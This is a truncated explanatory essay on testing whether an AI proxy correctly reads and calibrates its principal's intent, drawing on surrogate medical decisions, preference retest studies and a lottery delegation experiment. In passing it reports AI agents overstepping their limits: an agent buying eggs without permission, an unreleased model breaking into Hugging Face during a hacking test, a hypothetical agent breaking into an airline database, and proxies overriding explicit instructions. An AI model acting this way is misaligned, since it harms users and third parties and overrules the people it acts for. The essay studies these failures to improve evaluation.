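# Testing whether an AI proxy's reading of its principal's intent is accurate and well calibrated

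## What it means for a proxy to know its principal's mind

An AI proxy is a system that decides or acts for a person while that person is away. Suppose a traveller tells one to book the cheapest flight from Chicago to Lisbon on Friday, then boards a train with no signal. The cheapest ticket costs $540 and has a nine-hour layover in Madrid, while a nonstop flight costs $610. Taken literally, the instruction means the $540 ticket. But people who ask for the cheapest flight often mean the cheapest one they would put up with, and the instruction doesn't indicate whether this traveller would accept a nine-hour layover to save $70.

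The traveller is the *principal*, the person the AI acts for, and the booking system is the *proxy*. The proxy's hypothesis about what she meant or would choose is its *interpretation*, which ideally comes with a probability, such as a 70% chance that she would take the nonstop. To find out whether the interpretation is right, somebody has to show her the two tickets without revealing the proxy's guess and record which one she picks. This recorded pick is the *reference choice*.

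Agents that can buy tickets already exist. Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (November 2026) describes a search in which Meta's Muse agent compared a cheaper fare that had a tight layover with one that left more time on the beach, then asked the reporter whether to book. Google's Gemini agent took 21 minutes to find a fare and stopped twice, once for passenger details and once for permission. The reporter found this slower than booking by hand. An agent that asks about everything saves its user very little, so a proxy has to decide some things without asking.

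A proxy has to work out what its principal wants from incomplete instructions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an experiment in which people delegated choices between lotteries to an AI agent, argues that even an agent with no preferences of its own can go wrong, because people cannot fully articulate theirs. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a phone, distinguishes between details an agent can infer from the user's past activity and details only the user can supply, such as the circumstances of the present occasion. A traveller's old bookings may show that she always pays extra to avoid a layover, but they will not show that this time a friend in Madrid wants to meet her for lunch. Even an excellent proxy will therefore sometimes misread its principal, so it matters a good deal whether its confidence drops when it lacks evidence.

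### Accuracy, calibration and resolution

Whether a proxy knows what its principal wants is really three questions, each with a separate answer. *Accuracy* is how often the proxy's top interpretation matches the reference choice. *Calibration* is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the proxy is well calibrated, about 80% of the interpretations it holds at 80% will be right. *Resolution* is how well the probabilities separate right interpretations from wrong ones.

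Take a hundred bookings, each a choice between two tickets, and three imaginary proxies.

| Proxy | Right, out of 100 | Stated confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 99% every time | Accurate, badly calibrated |
| B | 70 | 70% every time | Calibrated, uninformative |
| C | 70 | 90% on fifty cases (45 right), 50% on the other fifty (25 right) | Calibrated and informative |

Proxy A guesses best, but anyone who relies on its 99% confidence expects one wrong ticket out of a hundred and gets fifteen. Proxy B's 70% confidence is accurate, but it doesn't help the traveller decide which cases to delegate. She can let B book everything and accept thirty wrong tickets, or let it book nothing. Proxy C guesses no better than B overall, but if it books only the fifty cases in which it is 90% confident and leaves the rest to her, only five of those fifty tickets are wrong.

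A's fault is also easier to fix. Once someone has counted its errors, they can calibrate A by replacing 99% with 85%. But A still gives the same number for every booking, so it has no more resolution than B. Relabelling can't improve resolution, which requires information to distinguish the proxy's hard cases from its easy ones.

Real models have the same faults. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict if a given user of the Luxembourgish news site RTL.lu would like or dislike a comment, based on between 3 and 72 of that user's earlier reactions. An off-the-shelf model with 8 billion parameters was right 54% of the time, while a simple tally of the user's past likes was right 59% of the time. The model's average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when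 it was wrong, so it was overconfident by about twenty points and its confidence was almost useless for telling right guesses from wrong ones. Further training on other users' reactions raised accuracy to 76% and brought average confidence within a point of that figure. It also widened the gap in confidence, to 78% for right guesses and 66% for wrong ones.

Before the extra training, the 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, but worse calibrated. The size of this effect may not carry over to other settings, because the result comes from one model family and one noisy dataset. It still shows that a good accuracy score cannot replace a calibration test.

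Overconfidence also appears beyond Luxembourgish comments. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. It also found that their confidence fell less than their accuracy as difficulty increased. If the same holds for guesses about a principal, a proxy will be most overconfident on the hard cases, where it most needs to wait.

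### Why absence matters

When the principal is present, they can correct a wrong guess in a sentence. In *UserBench* (2025), a test built around travel planning, the agent can ask whether the user would accept a longer layover to save money. A proxy that can't reach its principal has to book or wait while the fare changes, and if it books the wrong flight, the principal may not discover the mistake until they are at the airport, or may never discover it.

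Some of a proxy's mistakes are easy for its principal to spot, but others are not. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist, asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought them without permission, and they arrived at his door. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was improving the detection of ambiguous cases in which the model should ask. A traveller whose proxy books a flight with a layover she would have paid $70 to avoid may not notice the mistake, since she may well assume that nothing better was on sale.

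The deeper problem is that once the proxy has booked, the traveller never chooses between the two tickets, so there is no record of the choice that would expose a wrong guess. Statisticians call this a selective labels problem, meaning that an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge has released that defendant. Verification bias in medicine is closely related and arises when only some patients receive the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that scoring a model only on patients with recorded outcomes can badly distort the estimate of how well it will perform on everyone else.

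A proxy that asks its principal whenever it is unsure creates a version of this problem. Its log contains the principal's answers to the hard cases but none for the cases the proxy settled alone, so the log can't be used to find any errors the proxy made confidently.

A successful booking is weak evidence that a proxy understands what its principal wants. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, imagines two customers whose agents book the same hotel. One customer wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting. At current prices the hotel is best for both, and the platform's records of the two bookings are indistinguishable. Gupta is concerned that the platform can't tell from these records whether to invest in soundproofing or transport links, but the example also applies to the proxy. If it booked the hotel because it thought the guest wanted quiet, when she wanted a short walk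 to her meeting, it matched her choice by luck and will choose wrongly once a quieter hotel opens farther away.

Doctors faced this problem long before AI proxies existed. In most US states, when a patient can no longer decide and has named nobody to do so, the law directs clinicians to a surrogate, usually a relative, who must try to make the decision the patient would have made. This rule is called *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) describes the factual half of the rule as the "counterfactual question" of what this patient would have decided in these circumstances, if able.

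When a patient is incapacitated, no one can ask them whether their surrogate has judged their wishes correctly. Researchers have therefore put hypothetical scenarios to people who could still answer, and had each person's surrogate guess the answers independently (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). Across 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. A surrogate's confidence may also be a poor guide to accuracy. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of pairs agreed on the goals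 of end-of-life care, and agreement had little to do with how confident the surrogate was.

A test of an AI proxy has to use the same design as those studies. The tester must have the principal choose in cases where she would normally be absent, and keep her answers from the proxy until it has guessed them.

### A reasonable person, or this person

A different measure has had more public attention. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, July 2026) proposes measuring the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what the AI did. The name puns on the Gini coefficient of income inequality and refers to the genie that grants wishes literally. The paper describes two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie takes the request literally and returns something the user never intended, such as a coffee plantation instead of a cup of coffee. A "golem" genie delivers what the user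 wanted but does harm to get it, for instance by breaking into an airline's database to get a seat on a full flight.

They propose judging both by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, and they accept that this needs human judgement. They would score agents on their worst behaviour, weight each failure by its harm, and mark down an agent that avoids trouble by stalling or by asking the user too many questions. A follow-up essay, *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026), applies the idea to a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model, during a hacking test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

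Judges can apply this standard without knowing the user, so one benchmark works for everybody. It also protects third parties. Some travellers might be glad to have a seat that their agent had stolen, and a test based only on their wishes would count the theft as a match.

The coefficient doesn't help with the layover, because a reasonable person might take either ticket and an agent that books either one passes. Schneier and Raghavan briefly acknowledge this limit with the example of a friend who brings hot coffee to someone who wanted it iced. They treat that as ordinary misunderstanding and genie behavior as something stranger, but ordinary misunderstanding is most of the problem for a proxy. Schneier's later essay *AIs as Modern Genies* restates the coefficient as drift from "what a person really meant", which sounds like the personal standard. The two standards give the same answer in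 the coffee plantation case and different answers wherever reasonable people differ.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, combines them. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) describes the agent as an extension of the principal rather than a substitute who pursues the principal's best interests. The agent must interpret instructions "as the agent reasonably understands the principal would wish". The agent is therefore trying to identify this principal's wish, and must make a reasonable effort to do so. An agent who makes a sensible but wrong guess may have done its duty, but the traveller still has the wrong ticket, so an accuracy score has to count the guess as a miss. A wrong guess held with 60% confidence does not count against the proxy's calibration, provided that about six in ten such guesses are right.

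Medicine ranks the standards for deciding on a patient's behalf: written instructions come first, then what this patient would have wanted, and the patient's best interests only when little is known about their preferences, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. The ranking matters most when values conflict. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that clinicians could default to a treatment if it were clearly best, but that the choice often depends on how the patient would weigh one risk or benefit against another. The choice between nine hours and $70 likewise depends on how the principal weighs time against money.

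Still, a general rule can predict individuals' choices surprisingly well. Shalowitz and colleagues tried one that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would not want it otherwise. On a set of fairly easy scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%.

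Such a rule cannot find the exceptions. In one survey they cite, 75% of 1,311 adults would not want life support in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that refuses it for everyone is always wrong about the same quarter of people. If the rule gave each refusal 75% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated on that group but have no resolution, like proxy B.

Language models may end up in the same position even when they have personal information about someone. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) concludes that models given a description of someone are better at producing answers that fit the description than at reproducing the individual's own answers. It cites a large study of "digital twins", models supplied with a person's answers to more than 500 questions, whose responses had an average correlation of only 0.20 with that person's own. A twin's answer can be plausible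 for someone who fits the description but wrong for the actual person, and the error can be found only by comparing the answer with that person's own choice.

To test a proxy, an evaluator first decides which of the principal's choices count as the reference. The evaluator then builds a test from cases the proxy could not have learned from, and scores the proxy's guesses, then its confidence in them. If a language model does some of the judging, the evaluator has to correct its judgements against the principal's own. Finally, the evaluator sets the confidence level at which the proxy may act alone, and checks that the result still holds once it does.

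## Deciding what counts as the principal's actual choice

An evaluator can find out which ticket the traveller would have bought in several ways. The evaluator can show her both tickets and let her pick, show her only the proxy's choice and ask whether it is acceptable, have her think the matter through before deciding, or wait until she is home and ask whether she was happy with the flight. The same traveller might pick the nonstop when shown both tickets, approve the layover when shown it alone, prefer the layover after an hour's thought, and regret it after the trip. A proxy's score means little until the evaluator specifies which of these answers it had to match.

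The choice the principal makes before seeing the proxy's guess is the closest match to what the proxy is meant to predict, because it is what she would have chosen if the proxy could have reached her. It can still mislead, because a hypothetical ticket costs her nothing and she may pick a nonstop flight she would not really pay for. The layout of the options can also sway her. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Shuffling the options addresses the layout problem, but she is still choosing without spending real money.

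Approval measures whether the principal finds the proxy's proposal good enough. Sometimes that is all she cares about, but it is a much lower standard than matching the choice she would have made herself. If she would accept either a nonstop flight or one with a layover, a proxy that always books the nonstop and a proxy that always books the layover will both get perfect approval, even though they never book the same flight.

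A judgement after reflection measures what the principal would stand by once she had weighed the matter. That suits decisions she would have thought hard about anyway, such as surgery, but she would never have deliberated like that over a $70 difference. Whoever helps her reflect may also steer her, and longer thought need not produce a firmer answer. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. On contested cases, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they kept to it, probably because close calls were both slower and less stable.

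Satisfaction afterwards measures how things turned out, including luck. Someone who would choose the same nonstop flight again tomorrow will still rate it poorly if it sits on the tarmac for six hours, and she can't compare it with the flight she didn't take. Ratings of the same thing can also change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which analyses the human feedback that developers use to train language models, describes one person who scored the same chatbot answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The analysis was looking for inconsistencies, so the example shows how far a rating can move, not how often it does. In medicine, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that a patient who recovers may not give the answer she would have given before she fell ill.

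For most delegated decisions, the reference should therefore be the independent choice. The other three are worth recording but should be labeled separately, because the same proxy can have a 95% approval rate and a 75% match rate.

### Why approval overstates agreement

When a software agent asks before each action, the user's approval can be weak evidence of what they want. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve carelessly. But in a coding study with 1,053 hired testers, the company replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17%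 early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers had none of their own code at risk, so real users may be somewhat more careful. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, probably partly because a plan gives them more to disagree with. An evaluator who has to rely on approvals should at least count considered approvals separately from those given by reflex after dozens of prompts.

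People who read a suggestion are still influenced by it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. When people worked unaided, the majority endorsed 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When other groups saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. One presentation identified the labels as AI-generated. The annotators who saw suggestions worked no faster, but they felt more confident in their answers.

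This matters a great deal if researchers then use the labels to grade the model. Against the unaided labels, GPT-4 had an F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, of 0.47, and Meta's Llama had 0.44. Against labels from people who had seen that model's own suggestions, each scored 0.79. Some suggestions may have taught the annotators something, and a traveller might likewise learn from her proxy's proposal, but the proxy's task was to predict what she would do without it.

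In Wu's own experiment, fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers, picked the better one in each pair, and explained their choice on a new page. On a fifth of the trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. They noticed 9% of these swaps. One participant praised the answer they had rejected as "specific and accurate". The technique is called *choice blindness*. In the original version, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps.

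We shouldn't expect 91% of travellers to overlook a swapped ticket, because these participants were judging unfamiliar text with nothing at stake. When earlier experimenters reversed people's answers on moral and political questions, people caught between a third and a half of the reversals. The risk that a swap goes unnoticed is greatest for choices the principal barely cares about, such as the wording of a routine email, and she is also most likely to delegate those.

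Wu also cites evidence that the effects of the swaps outlast the experiment. Manipulated preferences for faces carried over into later choices, and people whose political answers had been secretly reversed shifted their voting intentions. An evaluator therefore has to collect the principal's independent choice on a case before collecting an approval, because giving the approval first may alter the choice.

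### How often people repeat their own choices

Even when the principal chooses independently, she might have chosen differently on another day. *Retest agreement*, which is how often she makes the same choice when she faces the same case again, varies widely depending on what she is choosing.

In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, about 99% of each person's answers on easy kidney cases, where nearly everybody favoured the same patient, matched that person's usual choice. On contested cases the share was 86% to 88%. Misclicks don't explain the inconsistency, because the study asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. An immediate "are you sure?" is therefore no substitute for asking again next week. The instability was concentrated in cases where a participant's other answers implied that they saw the two patients as nearly tied. That is mildly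 reassuring for a choice like a flight, since a proxy that gets a near-tie wrong usually does its principal little harm.

Consistency between repeated answers varies more widely for medical choices. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer twice when asked whether they would want a test, but only 25 of 43 chose the same price band twice when asked how much they would pay for it. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* reports 83% agreement on whether being dead is preferable to the worst health state on a questionnaire. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, respondents chose between two packages of care or neither, and only 58% of the repeated choices matched. The packages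 differed on several attributes at once, which may partly explain the low agreement.

There is less evidence on consumer choices. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital twins, reports an average retest accuracy of 82% over 17 tasks, one of them a pricing study. That average gives partial credit for near misses on numerical questions, so it doesn't measure only how often people made identical choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people return after three days to compare the same pairs of AI responses, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had originally rated one response only slightly better. With so few people, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

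### The highest match rate a proxy could reach

If the traveller doesn't always make the same choice when asked again, no proxy can match her every time. The highest match rate a proxy can reach is usually above her retest agreement rate.

Suppose that in a given case she picks the nonstop with probability p, and that each answer is independent of the last. Two answers agree if both are the nonstop, which has probability p², or both are the layover, which has probability (1 − p)². Her retest agreement is therefore

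r = p² + (1 − p)²

The proxy can't know which way she will go on the day. Its best policy is always to name the option she picks more often, and it will then be right with probability

c = max(p, 1 − p)

Suppose a principal chooses between two options and independently picks the same one with probability 0.8 each time she is asked. Her answers on two occasions will agree 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04), but a proxy that always predicts her more likely choice will match 80% of her answers, the best possible rate. The proxy can predict her answer better than her own retest does because the retest varies as randomly as the original answer.

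If every case were equally uncertain, the evaluator could solve the first equation and get the ceiling directly from retest agreement:

c = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

Real cases are mixed, and then retest agreement gives only a range. At one extreme, each case is either a certainty or a coin flip. For a certainty, r and c are both 1, and for a coin flip they are both 0.5, so over any mixture of the two the ceiling equals r. In every case between those extremes c is larger than r, which makes r the lowest the ceiling can be. The formula above gives the highest. This is because r, plotted against c, curves upwards, so for a given average r the average c is greatest when all the cases are alike. Hence

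r ≤ best possible match rate ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If the traveller gives the same answer on retest in 68 of a hundred cases, she may favour one option 80 to 20 in every case, and a perfect proxy would match her choice in 80. Or she may be certain in 36 cases and choose at random between two options in the other 64, and a perfect proxy would match her choice in 68. Asking her twice can't distinguish these patterns, but asking her ten times can, because she would give ten identical answers in about 11 cases under the first and about 36 under the second.

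So it is a mistake to treat a proxy's accuracy divided by retest agreement as its share of the maximum possible accuracy. If retest agreement is 68%, a proxy that is right 68% of the time would score 100% by that method, though it may have reached only 85% of the attainable accuracy (0.68 / 0.80). A proxy that is right 80% of the time would score 118%. For the health-state question above, 83% agreement puts the ceiling between 83% and 90%. For the AI responses, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%, taking the 68% agreement at face value.

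The derivation assumes there are only two options, so it doesn't apply to the Kenyan study. It also assumes that the traveller doesn't repeat her first answer just to be consistent, which would make her retest agreement too high. Finally, it assumes that the proxy knows her general leanings but nothing about what sways her on the day. A proxy that can see from her calendar that she has slept four hours may exceed the ceiling.

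Published figures also need care, because some studies report c under a name that sounds like r. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of the kidney study and analyses 404 people who completed at least three sessions. It reports that people changed their response 6% to 20% of the time. Its measure, like that of Boerstler and colleagues, is the share of a person's answers that match their most frequent choice, which estimates the ceiling itself. If everyone is equally unsteady, a share of 80% corresponds to retest agreement of about 68%. Mistaking the 80% for retest agreement and putting it through the formula would give a ceiling of up to 89%. The measure also overstates the consistency of people with few repeats, since someone who answers six times by coin flip will have a majority share of about 66% on average.

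### Preferences that form late or change

So far the traveller has had a preference to measure, but sometimes she has none until she sees the options. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who can't say what lug depth (the height of the tread) they want because they have never heard of it. The paper sorts a product's features by what a buyer needs before forming a preference. For *search* features, such as price, asking the buyer is enough. For *experience* features the buyer has to see examples, and for *credence* features somebody has to explain the subject.

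In a test of this, 25 people shopped for an imaginary sweater with ten features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone.

Their benchmark, CoShop, has AI agents talk with simulated shoppers who behave this way. After five turns, the agent recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences formed so far. None of the five models tested scored above 56% in any product category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given the full list of preferences at the start, but its shoppers ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time when they had to work out their preferences along the way. The agents could search well enough but didn't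 teach the shoppers enough to work out what they wanted.

The correct choice is easier to define in CoShop than in real life. Each simulated shopper has a correct item from the outset, and a preference never changes once it forms, so the shopper discovers an answer that already existed. A real person may have no such answer. For example, whether the traveller picks the layover could depend on whether the screen shows that Madrid's museums are open late. In that case there are two reference choices, one for each screen, and the evaluator has to decide which screen she would have seen if she had been booking for herself. The record of the case should therefore include the options and information she saw.

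The principal should also choose from what is actually on sale. A traveller who says she wants a nonstop for $400 has revealed very little about what she would do if it cost $610. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, gives its simulated users some wishes that no product satisfies, and fallback values for when the search fails.

Other preferences exist but don't last. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once, and studies that asked more often found more change. Part of that increase comes from having more chances to record an inconsistent answer. A patient who never changes her mind but gives her usual answer only 90% of the time will appear to change 18% of the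 time if asked twice, and 52% of the time if asked seven times, the most in any study reviewed.

But noise can't explain all the changes, because they were also associated with patients' health, their emotional state and how well they understood their prognosis. Some wishes are also more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they placed on being comfortable was stable for 86% of them, but the importance they placed on extending life was stable for only 61%.

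An evaluator can separate noise from change by repeating some cases after a few days and others after several months. If agreement is 80% at the short interval and 65% at the long one, the extra fifteen points of disagreement are probably due to change. Deciding which answer should then count is harder. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would favour their earlier answers, or working out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

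A proxy stands in for its principal at a particular moment, so a reasonable default is to use the choice she would make at that moment as the reference. The evaluator should date every recorded choice and prefer those closest to that moment, because old choices become outdated. Among the least steady participants in the kidney study, models trained on one session's answers became less accurate as later answers accumulated in three of four tests.

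### Why the crowd's choice is a poor substitute

Collecting repeated, dated choices from one person is tedious, and a large pool of other people's choices is often already available. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) tested how well such a pool represents its members. It used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. The study ranked the chatbots separately for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, then correlated each personal ranking with the overall one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which adjust scores after each contest, and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates every chatbot's strength from all the votes at once.

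The correlation of 0.04 is weak evidence for the study's conclusion that the typical user's preferences bear almost no relation to the consensus. These users averaged about 59 queries each. With two of the twenty chatbots compared per query, that is roughly six comparisons per chatbot. A ranking built on so few comparisons would correlate poorly with the consensus even if the user shared the consensus exactly. Elo may give a higher figure, 0.43, because it starts every chatbot at the same score and adjusts it in small steps, so a few odd votes affect it less. The study didn't retest users to measure how consistent their rankings are. Still, even a correlation of 0.43 leaves a lot of room for a person to differ from the crowd.

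The kidney data show the same point more clearly, because each person answered the same question many times. In one contested case, 53% of all answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, yet individuals stuck to their own usual choice 86% of the time. The near-even split came mostly from two groups of people with fairly firm and opposite views. Someone who always guessed the more popular choice would have been right 53% of the time, while someone who guessed each person's usual choice would have been right about 86% of the time.

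People differ less on ordinary cases. Boerstler and colleagues fitted statistical models to the participants' answers and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, and models of the same person in two different sessions agreed on 80%. The second figure would be higher if each session had supplied more data. A crowd average will therefore score fairly well on a test full of easy cases.

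### Predicting a choice and respecting it

Even if the evaluator has done all this and the proxy's guesses match, some medical ethicists would say that something is still missing. They criticise the *personalised patient preference predictor*, a proposed language model that would learn from a patient's emails, posts and medical records. Once the patient could no longer say which treatment they wanted, the model would predict what they would choose.

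Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, argue that even a highly accurate prediction respects a patient's autonomy less than an advance directive, the written instructions a patient made while still able. One of their reasons is that a directive records a preference the patient actually formed, while a prediction only infers one. The other, which would apply even if the prediction were perfect, comes from the philosophers Buchanan and Brock. A directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary" because the patient decides something by writing it, much as signing a contract does more than show a willingness to be bound.

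Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, separates accuracy from justification and presents a dilemma. If the patient's records contain their views on the treatment in question, the family and doctors would do better to read those statements in context, with dates. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and present them in the patient's own voice. Marchegiani would prefer software that finds the patient's statements and quotes them.

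The dilemma is less convincing for a proxy that learns from choices. A hundred old bookings may show how much the traveller will pay to save an hour, though she has never stated it and no single booking is enough to establish it. This evidence is specific to her, and a search for her statements would miss it.

According to Funer and Hempeler, the predictor's defenders concede that respecting autonomy is more than satisfying preferences. The defenders answer that respect for autonomy comes in degrees, following medicine's usual ranking of standards, and they intend the predictor for patients who left no instructions. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* they add that, since nobody can check the answer with the patient, a predictor should be judged by whether it does better than the alternatives. They also welcome a suggestion that the model could draft an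 advance directive for a healthy person to edit and approve. That would turn a prediction into a decision, although the experiments on anchoring give reason to worry about how much of the draft the person would approve without considering it.

The defenders have the stronger argument when the principal has left no instruction, because somebody has to guess and an accurate guess serves her better than a poor one. But the objection stands when she has left one, and the match rate doesn't account for it. Suppose the traveller tells her proxy to book the $540 ticket however long the layover. The proxy predicts that she would have given in at the checkout and bought the nonstop, so it books the nonstop, and she admits that she would have. This counts as a success in the match rate, even though the proxy has overruled her. An evaluator has to count overridden instructions separately, whether or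 not the prediction was right.

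## Building a held-out test

To score the traveller's proxy, an evaluator needs a set of cases that she and the proxy have both answered, neither having seen the other's answer. The work goes in this order:

1. Define the decisions the proxy will face. "Travel" is too vague, but "choosing among the fares on sale for trips she has already decided to take" settles which cases belong in the test.
2. Sample cases from those decisions, at random and from real requests where possible. The sample has to include cases the proxy would settle without asking, because its errors there would otherwise go unseen.
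3. Fix what the proxy may see. For each case, that means the instruction, the options and the record of her earlier behaviour as it stood at that moment.
4. Run the proxy and save its top interpretation, along with the probability it gives each option. Save the model version and the prompt too, because a later version may answer differently.
5. Have the principal choose independently from the same options, in shuffled order. Whoever runs the session shouldn't know the proxy's answers either, or they may give them away.
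6. Compare the two sets of answers, using scoring rules written down beforehand. If the evaluator then adjusts the proxy to fix its misses, the next score needs fresh cases.

The mix of cases has a large effect on the match rate. Suppose nine in ten of the traveller's bookings are routine and one in ten is expensive, and the evaluator samples equal numbers of each to get enough expensive ones. A proxy that is right on 90% of the routine bookings and 60% of the expensive ones will score 75% on the sample, but it would be right on 87% of her actual bookings (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60%). Oversampling the expensive cases is fine as long as the evaluator weights the results by the real proportions.

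### The lottery experiment

The economists Ellis and Huang followed most of these steps in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, and their design is worth copying. They recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person first chose between two lotteries in 13 problems, for example a sure sum or a chance of a larger one. They then had to spend at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems, and they could look back at their choices as they wrote. Next, they decided whether an agent acting for them should receive their choices or their instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, which served as the reference.

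For each person, the researchers set up two agents running on the language model Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the 13 earlier choices and the other saw the written instructions. Each then predicted the 13 new choices.

A bonus gave people a reason to take every stage seriously. A random draw selected one of four sets of answers to the new problems: the first agent's, the second agent's, those of the agent the person had picked, or the person's own. The experimenters then played one lottery from that set for real money, so careless instructions could cost the person who wrote them money. Participants did not know that their last 13 choices would be used to score the agents. If they had known, some might have chosen whatever fitted their instructions.

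The researchers excluded 29 of the 296 people who finished, leaving 267. Six had written instructions that revealed nothing about their preferences (one wrote "select A"). The other 23 had pasted text into the box, so someone else or a chatbot might have written it.

| What the predictor had to go on | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
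| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| The same 13 choices, fed to a standard economic model | 75% |

The economic model estimates each person's risk aversion and allows for random error. Its one-point lead over the agent given the same data could easily be due to chance, but the three-point gap between choices and instructions could not.

Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder problems or from those designed to provoke inconsistent choices. With two choices from easy problems, where one lottery was plainly better, the agent reached only 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), which used digital twins to predict how people would rate messages, likewise found that predictions were about as accurate with one to seven past ratings as with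 more. An evaluator can therefore use a few of the principal's choices to teach the proxy and keep most for the test.

The instructions seem to have done worse because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent using them reached 73%. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as people's own. The main results held when the researchers replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, except that GPT-5.4 overrode instructions more often. When an agent had both sources and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%.

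Participants were poor at predicting which agent would match them more often. Excluding ties, 56% picked correctly, which is not reliably different from chance.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the two agents disagreed on only a quarter of the problems, or about three per person. With so few disagreements, chance often decided which agent did better, and someone with good judgement could easily have been wrong about it. People also expected much larger differences between the agents than there were, which is better evidence of misjudgement.

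The experiment has other limits as a model for testing a proxy. The agents returned choices without probabilities, so their calibration can't be tested. The 74% also depends on the researchers' mix of problems. The agent was right on 99% of the easy ones and about 70% of the rest, so it would have scored about 84% if half had been easy. And the new problems were mostly slight variations on the old ones, so the experiment mainly tested familiar decisions.

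### Ways to split the record

If the principal has already made many choices, the evaluator can hold some of them back instead of collecting new ones. There are four common ways to do it, and they test different abilities.

| Split | What the evaluator holds back | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| By case | A random share of her choices | The proxy can fill gaps among familiar decisions |
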